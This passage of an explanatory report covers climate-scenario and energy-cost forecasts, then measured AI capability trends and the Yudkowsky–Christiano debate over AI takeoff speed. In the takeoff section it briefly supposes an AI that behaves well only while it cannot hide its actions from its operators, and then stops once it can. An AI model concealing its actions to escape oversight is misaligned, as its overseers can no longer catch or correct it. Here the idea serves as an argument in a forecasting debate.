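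*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven scenarios that climate modellers are now running for the IPCC's next assessment. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates how much warming each would cause, using a simple climate model. The table shows five of the seven scenarios and the highest scenario from the previous set.

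| Scenario | CO2 in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Total CO2, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming by 2100 since 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous highest | 126 | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-Low | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Low-to-Negative | −25 | 384 | 1.7°C |
| Very Low | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C |

The top of the range of projected warming stayed between 4.6 and 4.9°C for three generations of scenarios, then fell by more than 1°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the old top implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. But the old top is 1.7°C above the path under current policies, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress. The rest arises because the old top was a worst case that was never very likely.

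Projections of high emissions now depend partly on a break in the rapid growth of renewables. In the High scenario, this growth slows substantially and governments roll back climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that the costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries could fall more slowly if, for example, countries could not easily trade the materials for them.

The High-to-Low scenario resembles path B. Emissions stay high until about mid-century, then fall to zero by 2100 as a rich world with advanced technology cuts them. Warming in 2100 is almost the same as in the Medium scenario, which continues the policies in force in 2025. Temperatures in the two scenarios diverge after 2100, because the Medium scenario still has emissions of 34 billion tonnes a year at that point and keeps warming.

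The lowest scenarios also rely on technology to remove CO2 from the air. In the Low-to-Negative scenario, the world removes 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, about 60 years of today's emissions. By 2100, machines that filter CO2 from the air remove about 16 billion tonnes a year. Many removal methods are at an early stage, so they have no long cost record to extrapolate. The nearest technology with a long history is capturing CO2 and storing it underground, and according to Way and colleagues, its cost has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

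### A fast transition without a breakthrough

Way and colleagues applied the probabilistic cost forecasts described earlier to three futures for the whole energy system. Useful energy grows by 2% a year until 2070 in all three, so the comparison is between different ways of supplying the same services.

| Scenario | Growth of solar, wind and batteries | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Transition | Slightly below past rates for about ten years, then slowing | Almost gone by about 2050 |
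| Slow Transition | Slows immediately | Dominant until mid-century, gone by about 2070 |
| No Transition | Very slow | Still dominant for decades |

For each scenario, they simulated many possible cost paths for every technology and added up the total cost. They then discounted future costs, giving a dollar less weight the later someone spends it. The Fast Transition had about an 80% chance of being cheaper than No Transition. Its expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%, not counting climate benefits. The Slow Transition saved less because the world kept buying large amounts of fossil fuel for decades. Another scenario, built around nuclear power, cost about $25 trillion more than No Transition at the lower discount rate.

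The IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated that keeping warming below 2°C would reduce world economic output in 2050 by 1.3–2.7%. Way and colleagues argue that such estimates come from models whose costs are far too high. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% yearly fall leaves 77% of the original cost, while a 15% yearly fall leaves 20%.

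Many modellers also set a floor below which a technology's cost cannot fall, but actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues used none, saying they knew of no evidence for them. Farmer's later forecast does include a floor for wind power, so the savings from wind may be smaller than the 2022 paper implies.

To allow for unreliable sun and wind, the Fast Transition scenario includes batteries that can hold 30% of an average day's electricity and enough stored fuel to back up the grid for a month each year. Electricity networks cost $670 billion a year in 2050, compared with $530 billion without a transition, but the whole energy system still costs less, at $5.9 trillion a year instead of $6.3 trillion. This is a reasonable answer to the reliability concern for the world as a whole, but the calculation uses global average costs, so it cannot show whether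 a particular country could build the lines and storage it needs in time.

Another objection is that factories, builders and planning offices cannot keep up such rapid growth. Way and colleagues reply that they assume slightly slower growth than in the past, and that they see no major obstacle in land, raw materials or manufacturing. They also say clean technologies could replace all but about 5% of the existing system in 20 years without necessarily closing plants early. Ordinary turnover alone would not achieve that. If all new capacity were clean from the start and the system grew by 2% a year, the clean share after 20 years would be about 87% with plants that last 25 years, and 60% with plants that last 50. The rest of the replacement would have to come from equipment that wears out sooner, such as cars, or from owners running old plants less.

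They agree that institutions are a serious obstacle and that governments would probably have to keep supporting demand. Solar construction fell in 2026 after China changed its electricity pricing, which shows how quickly a policy can interrupt growth. The 80% chance of savings applies only if people build at the assumed speed, which the paper does not forecast.

The Fast Transition is least certain for uses that are hard to run on electricity, such as some heavy industry and long-distance transport. For these, it relies on hydrogen, ammonia and other fuels made with clean electricity. Electricity accounts for about 60% of the cost of this hydrogen, so cheaper solar and wind power would lower its cost. But electrolyzers would have to keep up their current exponential growth for two decades, and their cost record is short and erratic. The model also omits about 10% of today's energy use, and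 emissions from farming and land use would have to be cut separately.

### Whether to wait for cheaper technology

If technology gets cheaper simply because time passes, waiting saves money. If it gets cheaper because people use it, waiting delays the savings. The DICE model, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992, makes the first assumption. It weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from climate change, and the US government has used it to estimate the harm from each extra tonne of CO2. The cost of cutting emissions in a given year is

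c(t) × μ^θ

where μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents and θ makes deep cuts disproportionately expensive. The factor c(t) falls over time whatever anyone does. In the standard 2016 version, the best policy is to start gently. After an initial drop, emissions rise until 2050 and reach zero only in 2130, with 3°C of warming by 2100.

Grubb and colleagues object that this formula makes each year's cost independent of what happened before. A country that had done nothing until 2060 could cut emissions by 80% that year for the same price as one that had spent 30 years preparing. They want models to include three missing effects:

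- Inertia makes fast changes more expensive than slow ones, because owners have to scrap working plant.
- Induced innovation is improvement caused by prices, policy or deployment. Across 30 articles that they cite, a 10% rise in energy prices increased energy patents by 3–6%.
- Path dependence means that past choices shape later ones. Rich countries with similar incomes differ almost threefold in energy use per person, and show no sign of converging.

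To show how much this matters, they changed the cost formula in DICE to

c(t) × [(1 − p) × μ^θ + p × k × (yearly change in μ)^θ]

Here p is the "pliability" of the energy system, between 0 and 1, and k depends on how long a transition takes. When p is 0, the formula reduces to the original, and society pays for the same cut again every year. When p is 1, society pays only while the energy system is changing, as when a city builds a railway and then benefits from it for decades.

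For a 30-year transition and the same estimate of climate damage, changing the technology assumption from p = 0 to p = 1 increases the best initial spending more than fivefold, from 0.055% of world output to about 0.3%. With p = 1, spending then declines instead of rising towards 1% over a century, and warming stays below 2.3°C.

Grubb and colleagues think the real value of p lies between 0.5 and 1, but they offer this as a hypothesis. Their evidence that deployment lowers costs is strong for solar power, where German subsidies of over a hundred billion dollars helped create a mass market. It is weaker for the energy system as a whole. In the wartime production records described earlier, only about half of the cost reduction was associated with production, and nuclear power became more expensive as countries built more of it.

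Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai showed in 2000 that induced innovation does not always favour early emissions cuts. If progress comes from research, it can be better to fund the research now and delay some of the cuts. If it comes from experience, early cuts can become more or less worthwhile, though their numerical example favoured cutting sooner.

More detailed models can represent these effects, but modellers often switch them off. Grubb's institute built a version of its global energy model with learning from deployment, then stopped using it because it was slow, unstable and hard to calibrate. *Modelling induced innovation for the low-carbon energy transition* (Pasqualino, Peñasco and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 24 models for energy and climate policy and found that only six generated innovation within the model. All 24 came from partners in one research programme, so the share may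 differ elsewhere. Grubb co-wrote both papers.

Pasqualino and colleagues point out that when a model makes technology depend only on time, a government using it can do little except wait for costs to fall. If technology depends on deployment instead, a subsidy can bring costs down sooner. They recommend using simple learning curves alongside models of the wider economy, because the curves are better supported by data but could miss a radical innovation.

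### Inventing new technologies or scaling up old ones

Researchers debated a similar choice in the early 2000s. In 2002 the physicist Martin Hoffert and 17 colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the world lacked the technology to stabilise the climate. According to Rutgers' *World Energy Analysis for Stabilizing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, which summarises their figures, holding CO2 at 550 parts per million, about twice its level before industrialisation, would take 15 terawatts of emission-free power by mid-century. Holding it at 450 would take 25 terawatts. NASA's *Energy for a Greenhouse Planet*, the abstract of a talk by Hoffert, puts the power then coming from fossil fuels at about 10 terawatts. It lists wind, ordinary solar power, nuclear fusion and solar power satellites among the possible sources of emission-free power.

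Two years later, the Princeton researchers Pacala and Socolow replied in *Stabilization Wedges* that humanity could solve the problem for the next 50 years "simply by scaling up what we already know how to do". They expected emissions to double from 7 to 14 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2054 without new effort, and proposed holding them flat. They divided the difference into seven "wedges", each an activity that avoids a growing amount of emissions, from zero at first to 1 billion tonnes a year by 2054, or 25 billion tonnes in total over the 50 years. They listed 15 activities that could each provide at least one wedge, from more efficient cars to less deforestation.

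The disagreement was limited, since Pacala and Socolow also wanted research on revolutionary technologies to begin immediately. They thought emissions would have to fall steeply after 2054. Their baseline also assumed that past trends in efficiency and cleaner fuels would continue. Without those improvements, carbon emissions would grow as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, and the plan would need about 18 wedges instead of seven.

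Solar power passed its target 29 years early. A solar wedge required 2,000 gigawatts of panels by 2054, about 700 times the capacity in 2004. As noted earlier, the world had about 1,850 gigawatts in 2024 and added 605 gigawatts in 2025. Reaching the target on time required growth of about 14% a year, but capacity grew by close to 38% a year. Wind power has also grown quickly, and was more than halfway to its own 2,000-gigawatt target by the end of 2024.

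Other wedges have barely started. One required adding 700 gigawatts of nuclear power, about twice the world's 2004 capacity, and total capacity has hardly changed since then. Another required 3,500 carbon storage projects the size of Norway's Sleipner, but Way and colleagues describe carbon capture as a very small sector with little growth. A proven technology can evidently stay small for decades if it does not get cheaper.

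Fossil fuels and cement produced about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, more than the 26 billion on the flat path and the 36 billion on the path without new effort. Struck (2011), in *Climate Scientist Fears His "Wedges" Made It Seem Too Easy*, reports that Socolow came to think the wedges idea had oversimplified the problem and created false confidence. He still supported the goal of flat emissions, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Tech Breakthroughs Needed to Address Global Warming*, while Hoffert wanted the United States to spend at least $30 billion a year on research and large demonstration projects.

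Hoffert's group was too pessimistic about ordinary solar panels, and neither fusion nor solar satellites supply commercial power today. But the panels of 2004 were too expensive for large-scale use, and Pacala and Socolow explicitly left costs out of their analysis. Solar became a serious competitor only after a long series of small innovations, many of which came from scaling up production.

Hoffert's point about scale has held up better. Solar panels supplied about 0.8 terawatts in 2025, counted as the fuel that power stations would have burned to make the same electricity. That is roughly a twentieth of the 15 terawatts he thought necessary. At the recent growth rate of 26% a year, solar alone would reach 15 terawatts around 2038. At the 13% a year that the International Energy Agency projects up to 2035 under stated policies, it would reach that level around 2049, but only if growth did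 not slow further after 2035.

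## What measured AI progress shows so far

Solar forecasters have decades of yearly figures. The comparable record of AI's general capability covers only about four years, and the pace of progress has already changed in that time.

### A faster trend since reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*). Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

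The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola. The others included a line with one bend, several curves that speed up gradually, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

Epoch judged the curves by hindcasting rather than by how well they fitted past data. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024, and each later round added one more observation. The main criterion was the forecast error over the following six months.

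Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. These lines imply that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For any one measure, though, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress will continue at its new pace or keep speeding up. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

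WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. The test could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. These fields are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Progress may have sped up less on work that is hard to check.

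It is also unclear how much of the change came from reasoning itself, because developers started using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more computation on each answer, all within a few months.

### How large the jump was

In Epoch AI's September 2026 update of the ECI trends, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best earlier models. The table extends the earlier models' trend past the first reasoning models and compares it with the reasoning models' trend.

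| Date | Old trend, extended | Reasoning-model trend | Gap in points | Gap in years of old progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| September 2025 | 139.0 | 151.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 2.9 |

The jump equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. By June 2026, the jump accounted for about a quarter of the gap and the faster pace for the rest.

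The break from the old trend was hard to see at first. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024. That was high but still within the trend's 90% range for the next record, about 127 to 138. In December, o1 scored 142.7, well above the top of the range, which was then about 139.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The method may explain the early date. A single line with a bend can't jump, so if the data do jump, the best-fitting bend tends to come before the jump. The two trend lines in the table, extended backwards, meet in about February 2024. A forecaster who took the date of the bend literally would wrongly attribute the acceleration to models released around that time.

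### METR's time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster since 2024. It put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from there, the best would have been about 12 hours in November 2026. METR's update that month reported up to 27 hours, which the seven-month trend would have reached about eight months later.

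Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company that devotes 1% of its computation to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more computers, but a company that already devotes half can only double it. In November, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the pace had not changed from the earlier estimate.

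The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. The Decoder reports that this upper limit was probably noise from limited test data (*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks in a test, researchers must guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The newer tasks METR used in November extend the range but make comparison with older models harder.

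Changing the tasks sometimes has little effect on the results. In January 2026, METR made new estimates for 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and most fell within the margins of error of the earlier estimates.

A time horizon is an average, and a model's results on many individual tasks differ greatly from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also varies greatly by kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because of the models' poor visual perception.

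### Claude Mythos Preview and the timing of releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The model seemed far ahead of Anthropic's earlier ones, and forecasters disagreed about whether it was a single jump or part of a faster trend. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

Whether progress looks smooth or discontinuous in Epoch's scores depends on whose models one counts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May, and Fable 5 scored 162.5 twelve days later. At the usual 14 points a year, that gain takes four months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, and Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend for the best models from all companies. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, likewise notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not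 far off the ECI trend. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models.

Release dates can make steady research progress look sudden. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each scoring four points higher than the last, but skips releasing one. The public sees no progress for eight months and then an eight-point jump.

They can also hide a change of pace. In the invented example below, the company's research speeds up from one point a month to two after month 12. It releases its best model in month 16, but in month 20 it releases only a weaker version of its newest one.

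| Month | Best model inside the company | Best public model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 104 |
| 8 | 108 | 108 |
| 12 | 112 | 112 |
| 16 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 128 | 124 |

An outsider looking at the public models would see a jump in month 16, then a return to gains of four points every four months, and would forecast a score of 136 for month 32. A researcher inside the company would see a lasting change of pace and forecast 152.

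Thezvi thinks unreleased models settle the dispute over Mythos in favour of a faster trend. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. No public model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September, although the trend line rose by about three points.

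Adding unreleased models can create a false acceleration too. If a researcher dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training, and the usual delay between the two is three months, the newer models will look three months ahead of the trend even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. A fair comparison dates every model by the same event. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch also tested its curves on daily values interpolated between releases.

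### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For 11 weeks, METR's researchers had access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and computation, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

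METR's overall estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this applies only to well-specified tasks. METR warns that the index favours work that is easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check of how much the baseline matters. The table compares Anthropic's best public model with the best from any company, using only the scores at the start and end of each period.

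| Period | Anthropic, points a year | Any company, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| Later pace divided by earlier pace | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Anthropic had the best model at the start and at the end, but was three points behind OpenAI in September 2025, so some of its public acceleration was catching up. The scores have margins of error of a few points, so neither ratio is precise, and the table doesn't cover the models that Anthropic trained after June. Still, the table is a good reason not to apply METR's figure for one company to the whole industry.

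METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research, though it considers this figure very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without growing its training runs any faster.

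In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and individual speed is not the same as a company's speed. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

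Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He adds that many of METR's conclusions match his own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's assessment is easier to believe because it was less favourable than the company's own account, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

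### Crashing waves and rising tides

Faster progress on a benchmark could reach workplaces in two ways. AI might go from nearly useless to reliable on one group of tasks after another, or it might get a little better at almost everything each year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) named these two patterns and tested which one fits ordinary office work.

The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those where a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. They wrote about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each one. People with experience of the job then gave the results more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits, but only as the bare minimum.

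Across all models, 60% of the results scored at least 7, and 27% scored a 9, better than an average worker. To find how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀ T

where p is the chance of success and T is the time a person would need. The slope β was only −0.27. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, it succeeds on about 53% of tasks ten times as long.

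METR fits the same kind of curve to its software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% chance of success on 27-minute tasks and a 50% chance on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies a slope of about −1.35, five times as steep as the previous curve. The table shows what each slope means for a task that a model can now do 20% of the time, if the length of tasks it can handle keeps growing.

| Growth in task length | Success with METR's slope | Success with the workplace slope |
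|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 49% | 25% |
| 100 times | 79% | 30% |
| 1,000 times | 93% | 36% |

With the steep curve, two years of tenfold growth turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which is a crashing wave. With the flat curve, the same growth raises success by only ten percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length their models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's latest update, but success rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. A worker can therefore tell little from a doubling time alone about how suddenly a job will change.

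The kind of task may explain much of the difference. In a long software task, each step often depends on the previous ones, and an automatic test fails the whole program if one part is broken. The sections of a long report may barely depend on each other, and a manager may accept the report despite a weak paragraph.

Some of the flatness may come from how task length was measured. METR paid skilled people to do most of its tasks and timed them, whereas Mertens and colleagues asked their raters how long each task would take. If those estimates are noisy, some short tasks will be counted as long and some long ones as short, which makes the fitted curve flatter than the true one.

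A smooth average can hide abrupt gains on individual tasks, as it can for a language model's individual skills. The flat pattern also appears within groups of occupations, such as management, but even these contain many different tasks. The results are good evidence that AI won't take over most office work in a single year, but much weaker evidence that no worker will be taken by surprise.

Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. Larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will do 88–97% of these text-based tasks to the minimum standard by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computation may slow. The newest models they tested date from the third quarter of 2025, so the trend does not include Mythos or later models.

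### Whether benchmark trends outrun real use

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark trends with figures that AI companies had published about their own work. He found that, at an 80% success rate, models could handle real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates of METR's time horizon from the ECI were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend, which would have more than doubled it.

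The limitations METR warns about explain part of the gap in level. METR times people who are new to a project, like a freelancer in the first week. Naam himself cites an estimate that someone who already knows the code may need only a tenth of that time. That would reduce OpenAI's 33-fold gap to about threefold, which the benchmark trend covers in six months. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

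Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already objected that METR's tasks were too unlike real work to support broad conclusions. For example, few of them penalize mistakes or require a model to use a scarce resource carefully. WeirdML V2 limits a model's attempts, and it was the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration. This is only one benchmark, but the result is what one would expect if developers had mainly improved their models under more forgiving conditions.

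Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because a small gap in reliability can produce a large gap in the 80% horizon when success rates fall slowly with task length. If real research work has a slope like the one Mertens and colleagues found, a model that succeeds on 73% of tasks instead of 80% would have an 80% horizon about 33 times shorter. With METR's steeper slope, the same seven-point difference would only roughly halve the horizon.

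Naam's finding about growth is the more serious challenge because a widening gap undermines a forecast, rather than just delaying it as a constant gap would. But people may give a model harder work as it improves. If researchers stop asking for routine 15-minute scripts and start asking for help with confusing 15-minute bugs, the measured success rate can stay the same while the model gets much better. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend.

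Revenue is another measure of real use, since customers can stop paying for a model that doesn't help them. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The increase in the growth rate came largely from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue grew.

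Total revenue growth can accelerate in this way even if neither company's growth does, just as a small, fast-growing sector can raise the growth rate of a whole economy. The revenue figures are strong evidence that benchmark gains have brought some practical benefit, but they do not show that AI's usefulness is growing as fast as METR's time horizon.

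## The dispute over whether AI will jump near human level

Trends in AI capability up to 2026 leave open what will happen as systems approach the full range of human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a jump, while Paul Christiano expects a very fast but continuous rise. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces their argument to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano later took over the gradualist side, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own.

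### Where they agree and where they part

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect extremely fast progress once AI outperforms people at research. Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole research field, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky thinks the last stage could take days or less.

They disagree about how much the world will visibly change before that. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice. He expects weaker AI to have transformed the economy before anyone builds the most powerful kind.

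Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in writing in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He did not deny that such an AI would have precursors. In his view, historians can always find some quantity that rose continuously, but the people living through the events may still experience a sudden break.

### Why a slightly worse version should come first

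Christiano argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, because it is easier to build. He also argues that this version will have almost as large an effect as the better one.

Competition for money links the two claims. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Christiano would not be very surprised if developers spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its yearly profit went from nothing to $1 billion, but he would be astonished if it went to $100 billion.

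Yudkowsky mostly grants the first claim but disputes the second. He says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. A gradual gain in ability can also cause an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would have a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. It would lose that reason once it was confident it could hide everything.

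AI Impacts has a good answer to the general point about thresholds. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets flew just above 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so they would reach it early, with an expensive gun. Bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. This reasoning works for thresholds that customers will pay to cross, but it does not apply to the AI that hides its actions, because no customer is paying for that ability.

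### Cases where few people were trying

If competition keeps progress smooth, jumps should mostly occur where few people are competing. The game of Go fits this prediction. One programmer had written most of Zen, a leading Go program, before Google DeepMind assigned a team to the problem and gave the team Google's specialised chips. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano thinks AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of trend, and that increased spending explains most of the gain. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

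The Atlantic speed record is harder for him to explain, because it jumped despite decades of competition between shipping companies. Yudkowsky concludes that spending on a broad field does little to prevent surprises. In 1903 the world spent heavily on transport but hardly anything on machines like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Similarly, companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI while one group spent $1 billion on a decisive method that nobody else had put even $100 million into.

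The dispute therefore depends partly on whether human-level AI will come from the methods everyone is already funding. In 2021, Yudkowsky said he could imagine this, but it did not sound to him like the usual history of technology. Since then, the main gains in general capability have come from language models, which all the largest developers are building. This favours Christiano so far, although human-level AI could still come from a different method.

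### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they have no science, cities or spacecraft. Yudkowsky argues that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with a fairly small number of genetic changes. Those changes helped our ancestors chip stone axes and outwit each other, and they later allowed humans to build nuclear reactors. A small change in design can therefore make intelligence far more general.

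Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than scientific ability, and that chimpanzees survive and reproduce quite well. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful from the start, so they should find a useful equivalent of a chimpanzee before they find the equivalent of a human. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to sharing discoveries in groups through language, so the gap between individual human and chimpanzee minds may be smaller than it looks.

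Yudkowsky thinks this reply explains away the only known case and then goes back to assuming that progress is smooth by default. He is right that a large leap is possible, as the human example shows. But AI companies can look for intermediate designs that would be useful to an employer, and evolution could not. The comparison doesn't show how likely those companies are to skip such designs.

### A missing insight

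If general intelligence is like a steam engine, which does no work when one essential part is missing, AI could remain limited until someone supplies the last idea. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that starts working only when somebody tells its designers about a particular training technique.

Steven Byrnes makes a more recent version of the argument in *Foom and doom 1*. He expects a future approach, different from today's language models, to need very little extra work to get from its first impressive results to far superhuman ability. A gradualist can reply that if one ingredient is easy to improve, some other ingredient will hold progress back. Byrnes answers that this cannot be true of every ingredient, so anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must believe in at least one bottleneck that takes a long time to remove.

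Christiano agrees that single projects often leap forward when they fix a mistake or adopt a new technique, but he doesn't expect this at the leading projects, which have already made the easy gains. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helped considerably on existing tasks, but he thinks the gain was not huge compared with what developers were getting from larger models. AI Impacts points out that few of the many simple things people have invented caused a large discontinuity.

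The matrix multiplication result of October 2026 is a reason not to rely too much on that reply, because one new idea caused a large jump even though several groups were already working on the problem. But Christiano's argument is about usefulness, and there would be more competition to find an idea that made AI much more useful than to find one in pure mathematics.

### A threshold of generality

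Another possibility is that AI becomes able to learn almost anything once it passes some threshold. Christiano expects developers to cross such a threshold early, because if generality is valuable, they will accept a slow or expensive system to get it. He therefore expects the first general AI to be weak.

Yudkowsky finds this plausible but thinks it leaves out the dangerous part. Unlike a primitive human, a newly general AI might already write code well, calculate precisely and master a game after a day of playing against itself. Its developers could also respond to the first exciting result by giving it a hundred times as much computing power. So even if the first general system was weak, the world might not get several years to adjust.

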